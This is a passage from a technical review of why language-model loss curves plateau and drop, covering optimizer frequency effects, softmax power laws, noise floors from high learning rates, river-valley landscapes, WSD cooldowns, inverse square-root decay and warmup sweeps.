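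The choice of optimizer can also make rare patterns slow to learn. In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) trained a small version of GPT-2 and divided the words to be predicted into ten groups by frequency, each with about a tenth of the data. SGD made little or no progress on the rarest words, while Adam made progress on every group.

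To check that frequency was the cause, they altered MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Half of the new dataset consisted of the original ten classes, with about 5,000 pictures each, and the other half consisted of about 10,000 new classes with five pictures each. Gradient descent without batch noise learned the common classes but made almost no progress on the rare ones, so the average loss plateaued. Adam learned both halves of the dataset.

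Kunstner and colleagues proved a version of this result for a simple linear model in which all examples of a class are identical and different classes share no features. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the loss on a class with frequency $\pi$ falls in proportion to $1/(\pi t)$, where $t$ is the number of steps, so a class that is 1,000 times rarer needs 1,000 times as many steps to reach the same loss. Under a simplified stand-in for Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient component, the loss falls exponentially and at the same rate for every class.

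Adam therefore removes much of the slowdown caused by a word's own rarity. Some rare patterns are still slow to learn, since Wang and colleagues' models learned rare tokens late even though they were trained with Adam. Predicting a common word can also depend on a rare pattern, such as an unusual grammatical construction or a fact that appears in only a few documents.

### Slow learning without rare patterns

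A competing explanation, which doesn't depend on rare patterns, is that the softmax function slows training. A language model's last layer gives every possible next token a score, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. To give one token nearly all the probability, the model must score that token much higher than the others. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the gradient shrinks as these differences grow, and that this alone slows training to a power law.

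Their argument follows a single-layer student network that learns to reproduce the probabilities of a teacher network. Let $\beta$ be the typical size of the student's scores, and let $\tau$ be the sum of the learning rates over all steps so far, which is proportional to the number of steps if the rate is constant. When the teacher strongly favours a few answers and the student's scores are already large but still far below the teacher's, the excess loss is proportional to $1/\beta$. Its slope is then proportional to $1/\beta^2$, and gradient descent gives

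$$\frac{d\beta}{d\tau} \propto \frac{1}{\beta^2} \;\Rightarrow\; \beta \propto \tau^{1/3} \;\Rightarrow\; L - E \propto \tau^{-1/3}.$$

The exponent of one third does not depend on how often anything appears in the data. But when the teacher's probabilities were nearly even, the student's loss fell almost exponentially.

The derivation assumes that the student's parameters stay proportional to the teacher's and that gradients have no noise. The result fits full language models well but has not been proved for them. Liu and colleagues found exponents close to one third in the Pythia models and similar behaviour in another family, OLMo. In Pythia, however, the scores stopped growing partway through training while the loss kept falling at the same rate, which their derivation does not explain.

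Tokens are learned at consistent times across random seeds, which Wang and colleagues regard as evidence against explanations based on the training process. This does count against random noise as the cause, but the softmax argument does not rely on noise and would also imply similar curves from different seeds. Their arithmetic experiment is harder to reconcile with an exponent that does not depend on the data.

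Both explanations may be right at different stages. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) predicts the exponent from two measurable properties of text: how much each additional word of context helps prediction, and how quickly the connection between words weakens with distance. Liu and Gore put the predicted exponent at 0.14 to 0.19. They say this agrees with early training, while the later part of the curve is steeper, with an exponent near one third. They hypothesize that the data determine the exponent early on and the softmax function determines it later, but say this needs further testing.

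### Margins that keep growing

A classifier can keep improving after it gets every training example right, because its margin can still widen. The margin is the distance between the boundary that separates two classes and the nearest training example. A wider margin often makes a classifier more reliable on new examples, but the training error is already zero, so it can't reflect the improvement.

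Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* how slowly gradient descent progresses for linear classifiers when a straight boundary can separate the data perfectly. A model with a single weight $w$ and a loss of $e^{-w}$ shows why. The slope of the loss also shrinks as $e^{-w}$, so each step is smaller than the last. After $t$ steps, $w$ has grown only like $\log t$, and the loss has fallen like $1/t$.

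With many weights, the examples closest to the boundary soon dominate the gradient, because the loss on the others is exponentially smaller. The boundary therefore turns gradually towards the position with the widest margin. The gap between the current margin and the widest one shrinks in proportion to $1/\log t$, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps. For example, the gap at step 1,000 isn't halved until about step 1,000,000.

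The validation loss can even rise during this process because the growing weights make the classifier more confident in its remaining mistakes. Soudry and colleagues point out that further training can still be worthwhile. Validation accuracy may show the benefit, but if the boundary moves slowly, training can continue for a long time without any validation example crossing it.

The proof covers linear classifiers trained by gradient descent with a small constant learning rate, and the restricted case of training only one layer of a deep network. Soudry and colleagues note that Adam changes which boundary training approaches. The result also requires zero training error. A language model trained on varied text for a single pass does not reach that, so slow margin growth is a more plausible cause of late gains in image classifiers than in language models.

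## How the learning rate hides progress

A high learning rate keeps the measured loss above what the same model would reach after brief training at a lower rate. The validation curve therefore doesn't show all of the model's progress until the rate falls. A calculation on a parabola shows how large the hidden part is and what it depends on.

### The noise floor

Take a model with a single parameter $x$ and a loss of $\frac{1}{2}\lambda x^2$, which is lowest at zero. The curvature $\lambda$ sets how steeply the loss rises on either side. Each batch gradient is the true slope, $\lambda x_t$, plus a random error $\xi_t$ with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. With a constant learning rate $\eta$, one step of SGD subtracts $\eta$ times this noisy gradient from the current position. Collecting the terms in $x_t$ leaves

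$$x_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,x_t - \eta\,\xi_t.$$

Squaring this and averaging over the noise gives

$$\mathbb{E}[x_{t+1}^2] = (1-\eta\lambda)^2\,\mathbb{E}[x_t^2] + \eta^2\sigma^2.$$

The first term on the right shrinks the error at every step, and the second adds fresh noise. After enough steps the two balance and the average squared error stops changing. Setting both sides equal to the same value and solving gives the noise floor:

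$$\mathbb{E}[x^2] = \frac{\eta\sigma^2}{\lambda(2-\eta\lambda)}, \qquad \text{excess loss} = \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[x^2] = \frac{\eta\sigma^2}{2(2-\eta\lambda)} \approx \frac{\eta\sigma^2}{4}.$$

The approximation holds when $\eta\lambda$ is small. With $\lambda = \sigma^2 = 1$, the floor is 0.026 at a learning rate of 0.1 and 0.0025 at a rate of 0.01. Training longer at the same rate does not lower the floor. Quadrupling the batch size cuts $\sigma^2$, and therefore the floor, to a quarter.

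Curvature has almost no effect on the result. A steeper parabola keeps the parameter closer to the minimum, but the same distance from the minimum adds more loss, and the two effects cancel. *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a gas in which heat spreads equally over all the ways the molecules can move, with the learning rate corresponding to the temperature.

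In a model with one parameter, the loss would fluctuate widely around this average. With many parameters, the fluctuations mostly cancel. If $N$ independent directions have equal floors, the standard deviation of their total is $\sqrt{2/N}$ times its mean, or about 0.14 percent for a million directions. A large model can therefore have a smooth validation curve despite a high noise floor. Averaging the scores of neighbouring checkpoints does not lower the floor.

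### Steep and flat directions

Real networks have steep and flat directions, and the parameters take far longer to settle along the flat ones. A high learning rate can therefore still help after the parameters have settled along the steep directions. If every direction had the same curvature, it would have little benefit once the parameters had settled.

Suppose the model has a second parameter, with a curvature of 0.001. The distance to the minimum shrinks by a factor of $1-\eta\lambda$ per step, so it takes about $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps to fall to 37 percent of its starting value. In the flat direction, that is 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 and 100,000 at a rate of 0.01. In the steep direction, it is 10 steps at the higher rate and 100 at the lower.

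The table shows four runs on this two-parameter loss. The steep direction has settled at its noise floor, and the flat direction starts with an excess loss of 0.1. Gradient noise in the flat direction has a variance of 0.001, so its noise floor is negligible.

| Learning rate | Excess loss after 2,000 steps | Excess loss after 20,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 throughout | 0.099 | 0.070 |
| 0.1 throughout | 0.093 | 0.028 |
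| 0.1, cut to 0.01 after 1,000 steps | 0.083 | 0.059 |
| 0.1, cut to 0.01 after 19,000 steps | 0.093 | 0.005 |

The early cut looks best after 2,000 steps. It lowers the loss by 0.024, nearly all of it within about 150 steps, because the steep direction settles quickly. But after the cut, the flat direction improves at a tenth of its former speed. The run that keeps the learning rate at 0.1 catches up by step 3,000 and ends with less than half the excess loss of the early-cut run. A late cut produces the same quick drop after the flat direction has mostly improved, and this run ends with a much lower loss than the others.

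The second row also shows that a flat curve can be misleading. After 20,000 steps at the high rate, the run has removed 98 percent of the excess loss in the flat direction. About 94 percent of the remaining excess loss is noise, and a short period at a lower rate would remove most of it.

*Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) studied this trade-off on a similar problem with 1,000 directions. As in the table, the variance of the gradient noise was assumed to be proportional to the curvature. The paper compared a greedy schedule, which chooses the learning rate that most lowers the loss at each step, with a schedule tuned for the loss after 250 steps. The greedy schedule reduced the rate far too early. It is the best choice if the gradients have no noise or if all directions have the same curvature and noise, so quick and lasting gains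 conflict only when there is noise and the directions differ.

Wu and colleagues studied software that tunes learning rates automatically based on results a limited number of steps ahead. On standard image datasets, it set rates several orders of magnitude too low, even with a horizon of 100 steps. An engineer who lowers the rate as soon as a curve flattens, and keeps it low because the loss drops, risks the same mistake.

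*Optimal learning rate schedules in high-dimensional non-convex optimization problems* (2022) works out the trade-off for any schedule on a single parabola. The expected loss has two parts. One is left over from the starting point and shrinks as the sum of all learning rates so far grows. The other comes from noise and shrinks only as the learning rate falls. If the rate falls more slowly than one over the number of steps, as it does under inverse square-root decay, the noise part eventually determines the loss.

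### The river valley

Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, proposed that the loss of a language model has steep and flat directions on a large scale. They compare the loss to a deep valley with a river at the bottom. The hillsides are the steep directions, and the river runs gently downhill along a flat one. At a high learning rate, the parameters bounce between the hillsides but move quickly downstream, while at a low rate they stay close to the river and move slowly.

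In the formal version, the river is a curve along which the gradient always points in the flattest direction. Wen and colleagues assume that all other directions curve upwards much more strongly, that the river bends only slowly, and that the loss is smooth nearby. They then prove that gradient descent without noise stays near the river and moves along it if its steps are small enough. After $k$ steps at a learning rate of $\eta$, the parameters have moved about as far as a point confined to the river would move in a time of $\eta k$, so doubling the learning rate doubles the progress made in the same number of steps.

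Their theorem for noisy gradients needs stricter assumptions. The river must be straight, and the noise must be equally strong in all the steep directions and absent along the river. For a model with $d$ parameters, the expected loss then splits into two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}[L] \approx L_{\text{river}}(\eta k) + c\,(d-1)\,\eta\sigma^2.$$

The first term is the loss at the run's current position along the river, and the second is the noise floor summed over the $d-1$ steep directions. Wen and colleagues give $c$ as one half, but the calculation above gives one quarter for their simplest example, which has a parabola across the valley and a constant slope along it. The conclusion depends only on the noise term being proportional to $\eta$, not on the value of $c$.

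A last theorem covers a cooldown in which the learning rate falls roughly in proportion to one over the number of cooldown steps. The noise term shrinks with the current rate, while progress along the river remains proportional to the sum of all rates. If the noise is strong, the loss drops faster during the cooldown than before it, even though the parameters move along the river more slowly.

To look for the valley in a real model, Wen and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 at a constant learning rate. They took the checkpoints at 20 and 25 billion tokens and mixed their parameters in varying proportions. The mixtures had a lower loss than either checkpoint, as one would expect if the two lay on opposite sides of the valley. The researchers then resumed training from the 20-billion-token checkpoint with a decaying learning rate. When they mixed that checkpoint with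 the new one at 25 billion tokens, the loss fell smoothly as the new checkpoint's share increased.

Their explanation for the valley is that some tokens are easier to predict than others. They illustrate it with a toy language in which each sentence consists of a city and the name of a resident. In some cities almost everyone has the same name, and in others the names vary widely. A simple bigram model, which predicts each word from the one before, keeps a separate score for every pair of city and name and turns the scores into probabilities with softmax. If $P_{ij}$ is the share of people in city $i$ with name $j$, the total curvature of that city's loss at the minimum is

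$$U_i = 1 - \sum_j P_{ij}^2.$$

This is about 0.02 for a city where 99 percent of residents share a name, and 0.9 for a city with ten equally common names. Predictable cities therefore make up the river and unpredictable ones the hillsides. By this account, a language model would improve steadily at a high learning rate on facts it can learn with near certainty, while its estimates of the odds among several plausible next words would stay imprecise until the rate falls.

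Wen and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning GPT-2 with either a constant or a falling learning rate on sentences about 3,600 invented cities, half of them predictable. The falling rate helped more in cities with more varied names, with a rank correlation of 0.39. The constant rate did slightly better in the predictable cities. The result fits the explanation, but the correlation is moderate and the language has only ten names.

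Wen and colleagues also trained ordinary language models with 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.2 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. After each cooldown, ordinary WSD returns to a checkpoint from the constant phase, which discards any progress the model made downstream during the cooldown. Their method, WSD-S, instead continues from the cooled model and raises the learning rate again. A single WSD-S run with cooldowns ending at 50, 100 and 200 billion tokens came within 0.006 in loss of separate cosine runs planned for each of those lengths. With equal computation, WSD-S did slightly better than ordinary WSD in most comparisons.

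Wen and colleagues trained one 0.6-billion-parameter model for 50 billion tokens with WSD-S and another with a cosine schedule. The two methods can reach similar validation losses in a single run. But after both models trained for another 50 billion tokens, the one that had spent longer at a high learning rate in the first half had a lower loss, whichever of the two schedules it followed in the second. The models had therefore differed in how well they could continue training, despite their similar validation losses. This agrees with the river picture, but other effects of training for a long time at a low rate could also explain it.

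### Measuring the noise

Two groups have since tested the noise term with numbers. Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2 with 124 million parameters for 10,000 steps, always with the same peak learning rate of 0.0006, and varied the rate at which a short cooldown ended. Except at the lowest final rates $\eta_{\text{end}}$, the validation loss lay on a straight line:

$$L = 3.145 + 110\,\eta_{\text{end}}.$$

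At the peak learning rate, noise therefore added about 0.066 to the loss. The last doubling of training data lowered the loss of Huang and colleagues' similarly sized model by about half as much.

The line stops fitting the results when the final rate is very low. The loss was lowest at a final rate of about 0.00005 and rose when the rate ended lower. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the cooldown, which at 1,000 steps was too short for the parameters to settle. From the slope of the line and a separate measurement of the noise, they estimated that the model had about five million steep directions, or 4 percent of its parameters. If so, the river contains most of the directions, whereas Wen and colleagues' theorems treat it as one-dimensional. Wen and colleagues describe a river with several dimensions as an extension but have not proved their results for it.

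In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues tested how the learning rate affects the speed of progress. They trained at constant rates of 0.0003, 0.0006 and 0.0012 for different numbers of steps, then brought every run to the same final rate over 3,000 steps so that the noise would be equal. When they plotted the loss against the sum of the learning rates over all steps, the three curves nearly coincided, so doubling the rate reduced the loss about as much as doubling the number of steps.

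Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, put the noise formula to a harder test. They wanted to predict a whole loss curve under one schedule from a run under another. For many directions at once, the formula becomes

$$L(\tau) \approx F(\tau) + \tfrac{1}{4}\,\eta(\tau)\,\mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma(\tau),$$

where $\tau$ is the sum of the learning rates so far, $F$ is the loss the run would have without noise, and $\mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma$ is the total variance of the gradient noise after Adam's rescaling. $F$ is the same for every schedule, so the difference between two schedules at the same $\tau$ comes from the noise term alone.

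Qiu and colleagues trained models with between 10 and 80 million parameters to predict small images piece by piece. They measured the noise directly and fitted only its coefficient. A value of 0.21, close to the theoretical 0.25, gave good predictions across several schedules, model sizes and lengths of training. Earlier attempts with a similar formula had worked less well, probably because they treated the noise as constant. For another type of network, adding a correction that the theory calls for sometimes made the fit worse, and Qiu and colleagues could not say why. They also note that nobody has yet confirmed the result on large models.

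Changing the batch size also tests this account, because it changes the noise without changing the learning rate. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) compares a run whose batches grew during training with a run that kept them small. The run with growing batches had a loss 0.0166 lower at the end of the main phase, but only 0.0053 lower once the learning rate had decayed to zero. About two thirds of the lead disappeared, as expected if it came from a lower noise floor rather than faster learning. A third run, with large batches throughout, had the highest final loss of the three.

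If a high rate hurts mainly through noise, very large batches should make it almost harmless. Meterez and colleagues tested this with a batch size of 4,096, well beyond what is efficient. A constant rate then generally beat cosine decay in runs longer than the Chinchilla rule recommends. But they averaged the parameters over many steps in the constant-rate runs, which also removes noise, so the result does not show that a constant rate alone would have been enough. *Straight to Zero* (2025) finds that the benefit of decay seems to shrink as batches grow. It also cites earlier work on image classifiers in which decay brought no benefit when each step used the exact gradient.

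Some of the bouncing would happen even without gradient noise. When $\eta\lambda$ approaches 2, each step overshoots the minimum by almost as much as the distance it started from, so the parameter swings from side to side. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) shows that networks training with exact gradients can spend long periods in this state. Their training loss fluctuates wildly, but averaging out the swings leaves a path of steady progress. Larger batches would not remove this extra loss.

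### Evidence for the valley

The measurements above support a noise term proportional to the learning rate. They provide less evidence about the shape of the loss, because Qiu and colleagues' formula works with any $F$ and does not depend on there being a river.

In *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler*, Dremov, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tried to make the valley visible by plotting the loss of a language model with 210 million parameters along two directions. One direction ran from the start of the cooldown to the final model, and the other followed ten optimizer steps. The plot showed a valley at the start of the cooldown, a less distinct one by the middle, and a simple bowl at the end. Dremov and colleagues call this strong evidence of a valley. But the first direction was chosen to lead to a better model, and the parameters were already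 moving along the second. A long, narrow bowl would produce much the same picture, and the plots show only two directions out of 210 million.

Their other experiment is more informative. They ran each form of cooldown nine times from a single checkpoint, with the data in a different order each time. Cooldowns that kept the learning rate high for longer produced models that differed more from each other, but the average of those models' parameters was closer in loss to a reference model that had trained for longer. So higher rates brought both more noise and more progress in the same runs, as the trade-off between steep and flat directions implies.

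Restricting updates to one kind of direction can test its role more directly than plots can. *AMUSE* (2026), a paper on optimizers, summarises earlier experiments that did this. Updates along the flat directions still reduced the training loss, but updates along the steep directions alone did not reduce it effectively. This is good evidence that lasting progress happens in the flat directions.

The evidence is weaker for the explanation based on predictable and unpredictable tokens. In *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay*, Belloni, Noci and Orvieto (2026) repeated the mixing experiment on a language model with 160 million parameters and a small image classifier with 334,000. Both had a valley between checkpoints from the constant phase and a smooth descent in the cooldown. The classifier had no words to predict, so the valley cannot depend on anything specific to language. A more general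 version of the explanation might still hold, since some images are also harder to classify than others, but Wen and colleagues' toy model does not test it.

Belloni and colleagues also checked whether the parameters move in different directions during the cooldown than during the constant phase. In both models, the main direction of movement early in the cooldown was steeper than the main direction just before it. The surface around the parameters also became more sharply curved as the learning rate fell. Both findings fit a descent from the hillside towards a narrow floor.

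A high rate may also slow progress as well as hide it. Liu and colleagues point out what happens if the valley gets narrower downstream. Let $y$ be the position along the river and $a(y)$ the curvature of the hillsides at that point. Parameters that bounce between the hillsides then feel an average push back upstream, towards the wider part, of

$$\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{4}\,\frac{a'(y)}{a(y)}.$$

If this push is as strong as the river's downhill slope, the run stops making progress. The plateau is then real at that learning rate, but a lower rate would let the model start learning again. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, lower rates gave slightly better losses for the same sum of rates, which suggests the effect exists but was weak. Those runs were short, and Liu and colleagues warn that the effect could matter more later in training.

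Most of the theory also describes simpler optimizers than Adam, which nearly all the experiments use. Wen and colleagues' theorems cover plain gradient descent and SGD. *Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape* (2026) extends the analysis to gradient descent with momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, but it leaves out Adam's separate scaling of each parameter.

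### Whether convex theory is enough

Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling*, offer an explanation they call "potentially much simpler". It uses the standard theory of convex functions, whose graphs never rise above the straight line between any two of their points. They found that an upper bound on the loss of SGD for such functions has nearly the same shape as the validation curves of a 210-million-parameter language model, including the sudden drop in the cooldown. They also produced the drop on a convex problem with two parameters. The bound requires the gradients to stay large, either because of noise or because the loss has sharp kinks.

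The two accounts overlap more than their descriptions suggest. Wen and colleagues' simplest valley, with a parabola across it and a constant slope along it, is itself convex. In both accounts, progress depends on the sum of the learning rates, and the extra loss depends on the most recent ones. Under either account, a flat stretch of the validation curve at a high learning rate does not show how good the model would be at a low one. Both also predict the usual shape of a WSD curve, so observing that shape does not favor either one.

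The loss of a neural network is not convex, and Schaipp and colleagues say they cannot explain why the theory fits so well. Belloni and colleagues found a partial explanation in their training runs of a language model and an image classifier. At nearly all the points they sampled in both, moving against the gradient also meant moving towards the final parameters. This property is weaker than convexity, but it means that the loss looks almost convex from the path that training takes.

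In one experiment, Schaipp and colleagues cut the learning rate roughly in half after 40,000 steps and kept training. The loss dropped at once, as their bound predicted, but then improved more slowly than predicted. Slow movement along flat directions would produce this pattern. But the bound leaves out so much else about real training that the mismatch is weak evidence for the valley.

A better test would be to look for a bump in the loss between distant checkpoints. If the river winds, a straight line between two distant points on it crosses a hillside, and the loss partway along can be higher than at both ends, which is impossible if the loss is convex. Researchers could take two checkpoints from very different stages of a constant-rate run, cool each one down so that it lies near the river, and measure the loss of mixtures of the two. A bump would rule out convexity over that stretch,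 while a smooth descent would fit both accounts and favour the simpler one. The mixing experiments so far have found no bump, but they covered only short distances, from 20 to 25 billion tokens in Wen and colleagues' experiment and the last fifth of the constant phase in Belloni and colleagues'.

The valley account also implies that moving a constant-phase checkpoint to the lowest point along the steep directions alone should immediately produce most of the gain from a cooldown, while moving it only along the flat directions should produce hardly any. The convex bound gives no comparable prediction because it contains only distances, gradient sizes and learning rates.

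## Inverse square-root decay and warmup

Popel and Bojar trained their translation models with inverse square-root decay, which *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced along with the Transformer. The learning rate keeps falling until the run ends, but more and more slowly. The noise it adds to the validation loss therefore takes longer and longer to disappear, and the parameters never stop changing.

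### The original formula

Vaswani and colleagues set the learning rate at step $t$ to

$$\eta_t = d^{-1/2}\,\min\left(t^{-1/2},\; t\,w^{-3/2}\right).$$

Here $w$ is the number of warmup steps and $d$ is the model's width, meaning the number of values it uses to represent each token. During the warmup, $t\,w^{-3/2}$ is the smaller term, so the rate rises linearly. The two terms are equal at step $w$, where the rate peaks at $1/\sqrt{dw}$. After that, the rate is $1/\sqrt{dt}$.

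The table uses the base model's width of 512 and 4,000 warmup steps. The last column gives the sum of the learning rates up to each step, expressed as a number of steps at the peak rate.

| Step | Learning rate | Share of the peak | Summed rate, in peak-rate steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.00070 | 100% | 2,000 |
| 16,000 | 0.00035 | 50% | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.00014 | 20% | 34,000 |
| 400,000 | 0.000070 | 10% | 74,000 |
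| 1,600,000 | 0.000035 | 5% | 154,000 |

To halve the learning rate, the run has to become four times as long. At step 4,000 that takes another 12,000 steps, and at step 400,000 another 1.2 million. The summed rate, by contrast, keeps growing. After the warmup it is approximately

$$\sum_{s=1}^{t}\eta_s \approx \eta_{\text{peak}}\left(2\sqrt{wt} - \tfrac{3}{2}w\right),$$

so in a long run, quadrupling the number of steps roughly doubles the sum, and there is no limit to how large it can get.

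### Small gains without a natural end

The noise floor is proportional to the current learning rate, so under this schedule it falls as $1/\sqrt{t}$. In the GPT-2 experiments of *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training*, noise raised the loss by about 110 times the learning rate. If the same factor applied here, noise would add 0.015 to the loss at step 100,000 and 0.008 at step 400,000. Falling noise would therefore lower the loss by less than 0.008 over those 300,000 steps, or about 0.00003 per thousand steps, which is too little to see on a validation curve. A short cooldown at step 100,000 would remove most of the 0.015.

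Lasting progress depends on the summed rate $S$. In a direction with curvature $\lambda$, the remaining distance to the minimum shrinks roughly as $e^{-\lambda S}$. Under inverse square-root decay, $S$ grows without limit, so even a very flat direction settles eventually. If the rate fell in proportion to $1/t^2$, $S$ would approach a fixed value and the flattest directions would stop short of their minimum. In the table, the summed rate between step 400,000 and step 1.6 million equals that of 80,000 steps at the peak rate, which is more than the total for all earlier steps.

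This progress is slower per step than at a constant rate. Suppose the excess loss from the flat directions would fall as $t^{-0.3}$ at a constant rate. If progress depends only on the sum of the learning rates, this loss falls as about $t^{-0.15}$ under inverse square-root decay, because the sum grows like $\sqrt{t}$. Each doubling of the run then removes 10 percent of this part of the loss instead of 19 percent. It also removes 29 percent of the noise, which a constant rate would leave in place. Both parts keep shrinking for as long as training continues. Someone has to decide when to stop, because the rate never reaches zero as it does at the end of a cosine or linear schedule.

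After eight days of Popel and Bojar's eight-GPU run on the larger dataset, another day of training would have lowered the learning rate by only 6 percent. Their results also give a rough estimate of how much of the late gain came from falling noise. Averaging checkpoints, which reduces noise, usually added about 0.2 BLEU late in training. Between 40 hours and eight days, the learning rate fell from 27 to 12 percent of its peak, so slightly more noise disappeared than remained. That reduction would account for roughly 0.25 of the 0.9 BLEU gained in that period, and the rest would come from learning. The estimate assumes that BLEU changes in proportion to noise, and it is probably low because averaging removes only part of the noise.

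### Why the square root

The standard theory of convex functions gives a reason for choosing this rate of decay. Let $R$ be the distance from the starting point to the best parameters and $G$ a bound on the size of the gradients. For SGD with a constant rate $\eta$ over $T$ steps, the usual bound on the excess loss, averaged over the run, is proportional to

$$\frac{R^2}{\eta T} + \eta G^2.$$

The first term accounts for starting far from the minimum, and the second for taking large steps. Their sum is smallest at $\eta = R/(G\sqrt{T})$, so the best constant rate for a run of $T$ steps is proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$. A rate of $c/\sqrt{t}$ stays close to the best constant rate for a run of $t$ steps, so nobody has to choose $T$ in advance.

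Ma and Chen (2026), in *WSqD*, use a shifted form,

$$\eta_t = \frac{c}{\sqrt{t+T_0}}.$$

The shift prevents the rate from being very high in the first steps. The rate starts at $c/\sqrt{T_0}$ and takes $3T_0$ steps to halve. Once $t$ is much larger than $T_0$, the shift has little effect. For example, at step 100,000, a $T_0$ of 4,000 lowers the rate by 2 percent. A short warmup still comes first. In their analysis, the best $c$ depends only on the ratio of $R$ to $G$, so the same value suits every run that is long enough compared with $T_0$.

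Their experiments on language models support this. Ma and Chen chose the base rate in a pilot run of 5,000 steps and reused it in runs of up to 60,000 steps, each with a final cooldown. The best base rate barely changed with run length, whereas the best peak rate for WSD did change. They also point out that *Power Scheduler* had reached nearly the same curve by fitting large experiments, with an exponent of 0.51 instead of 0.5 and a cap on the early rates instead of a shift.

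Meterez and colleagues compared inverse square-root decay with separately tuned cosine runs for models with 150 million and 300 million parameters. The longest runs used 32 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data for the smaller model and 16 times for the larger. A single run with inverse square-root decay stayed close to the cosine results at intermediate points. But as in their constant-rate runs, they averaged the parameters over many steps, so the result does not show how well the schedule would work without averaging.

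### What a longer warmup does to the later rate

In the original formula, the number of warmup steps does not appear in the rate after the warmup. A longer warmup lowers the peak but leaves every later rate unchanged. Some software treats the peak as a separate setting instead. In fairseq, a toolkit from Facebook for training translation and language models, the user chooses the peak, and the rate after the warmup is

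$$\eta_t = \eta_{\text{peak}}\sqrt{\frac{w}{t}}.$$

A longer warmup then raises the learning rate at every step after warmup in proportion to $\sqrt{w}$. The table shows the effect of quadrupling the warmup length in each version.

| Version | Warmup steps | Peak | Rate at step 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original formula | 4,000 | 0.00070 | 0.00014 |
| Original formula | 16,000 | 0.00035 | 0.00014 |
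| Fixed peak | 4,000 | 0.00070 | 0.00014 |
| Fixed peak | 16,000 | 0.00070 | 0.00028 |

With a fixed peak, the longer warmup doubles the noise floor at step 100,000, and the run needs 400,000 steps to reach the learning rate the other run had at 100,000. Someone comparing the two validation curves at step 100,000 might blame the slow start for the difference, when most of it could be noise from the higher current learning rate. Results on warmup length are therefore hard to interpret unless the experiment reports which version of the schedule it used.

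Popel and Bojar used Tensor2Tensor, which follows the original version. Its "learning rate" setting multiplies the whole schedule and is not the actual rate at any step. They warn that reducing the warmup also raises the peak learning rate, which some users did not expect.

The step counter has a similar side effect when the batch size changes. A run on eight GPUs reaches a given number of examples in an eighth of the steps. Because the schedule depends on steps, not examples, the learning rate at that point is $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.8, times that of a single-GPU run, ignoring the warmup. Popel and Bojar were surprised that the default setting worked so well on eight GPUs, and they explained it this way.

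### Warmup sweeps in translation

Popel and Bojar varied the learning-rate setting and the warmup on a single GPU, using the smaller of their two datasets. This table gives each run's peak learning rate, calculated from the formula, as a multiple of the default run's peak.

| Learning-rate setting | Warmup steps | Peak | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (default) | 16,000 (default) | 1.00 | Baseline |
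| 0.20 | 12,000 | 1.15 | Diverged |
| 0.20 | 48,000 | 0.58 | Slightly slower, then level within a few hours |
| 0.25 | 16,000 | 1.25 | Almost the same as the baseline |
| 0.30 | 16,000 | 1.50 | Diverged |
| 0.50 | 32,000 | 1.77 | Similar to the baseline |
| 1.00 | 40,000 | 3.16 | Diverged after an hour |
| 1.00 | 60,000 | 2.58 | About 3 BLEU behind after 8 hours, level after 3 to 4 days |

When a run diverged, its BLEU score first rose as usual, then dropped almost to zero and stayed there. This typically happened in the first few hours, when the learning rate was near its peak.

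The results depended on the length of warmup as well as the peak learning rate. A peak of 1.77 was safe after 32,000 warmup steps, while a peak of 1.15 was too high after 12,000. The longer warmup evidently let the model tolerate higher learning rates. But the exact thresholds probably mean little, because the setup was already close to instability. At the default settings, training worked well with a batch size of 1,450 tokens, but with 1,400 the score dropped after two hours.

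The run with 48,000 warmup steps caught up quickly, as expected from the original formula. From step 48,000, about five hours into training, its learning rate was identical to the baseline's. Its summed learning rate stayed behind by a fixed amount, equal to about 17,600 steps at the default peak rate. After four days, that would be 8 percent of the total.

On eight GPUs, a warmup of 8,000 steps instead of 16,000 gave slightly higher scores for a few hours and the same scores afterwards. With 6,000 steps, scores lagged, and with 2,000 the run diverged. Raising the learning-rate setting to 0.30 caused divergence after two hours. Either a longer warmup or gradient clipping, which limits the size of each gradient, prevented this divergence, but neither gave better final scores than the default.

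The single-GPU sweep also suggests that BLEU was not very sensitive to the later learning rate. Settings from 0.05 to 0.25 gave nearly the same curves, although the learning rate after warmup and the expected noise floor both differed by a factor of five. Faster progress at the higher settings may have offset the extra noise. These were individual runs on a dataset that the model could exhaust within days on eight GPUs, so the result might not hold for larger datasets.

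### Why warmup allows a higher peak

Gradient descent on a quadratic loss is stable only up to a learning rate of $\eta = 2/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the curvature in the steepest direction. Above that rate, the parameters swing farther from the minimum with each step.

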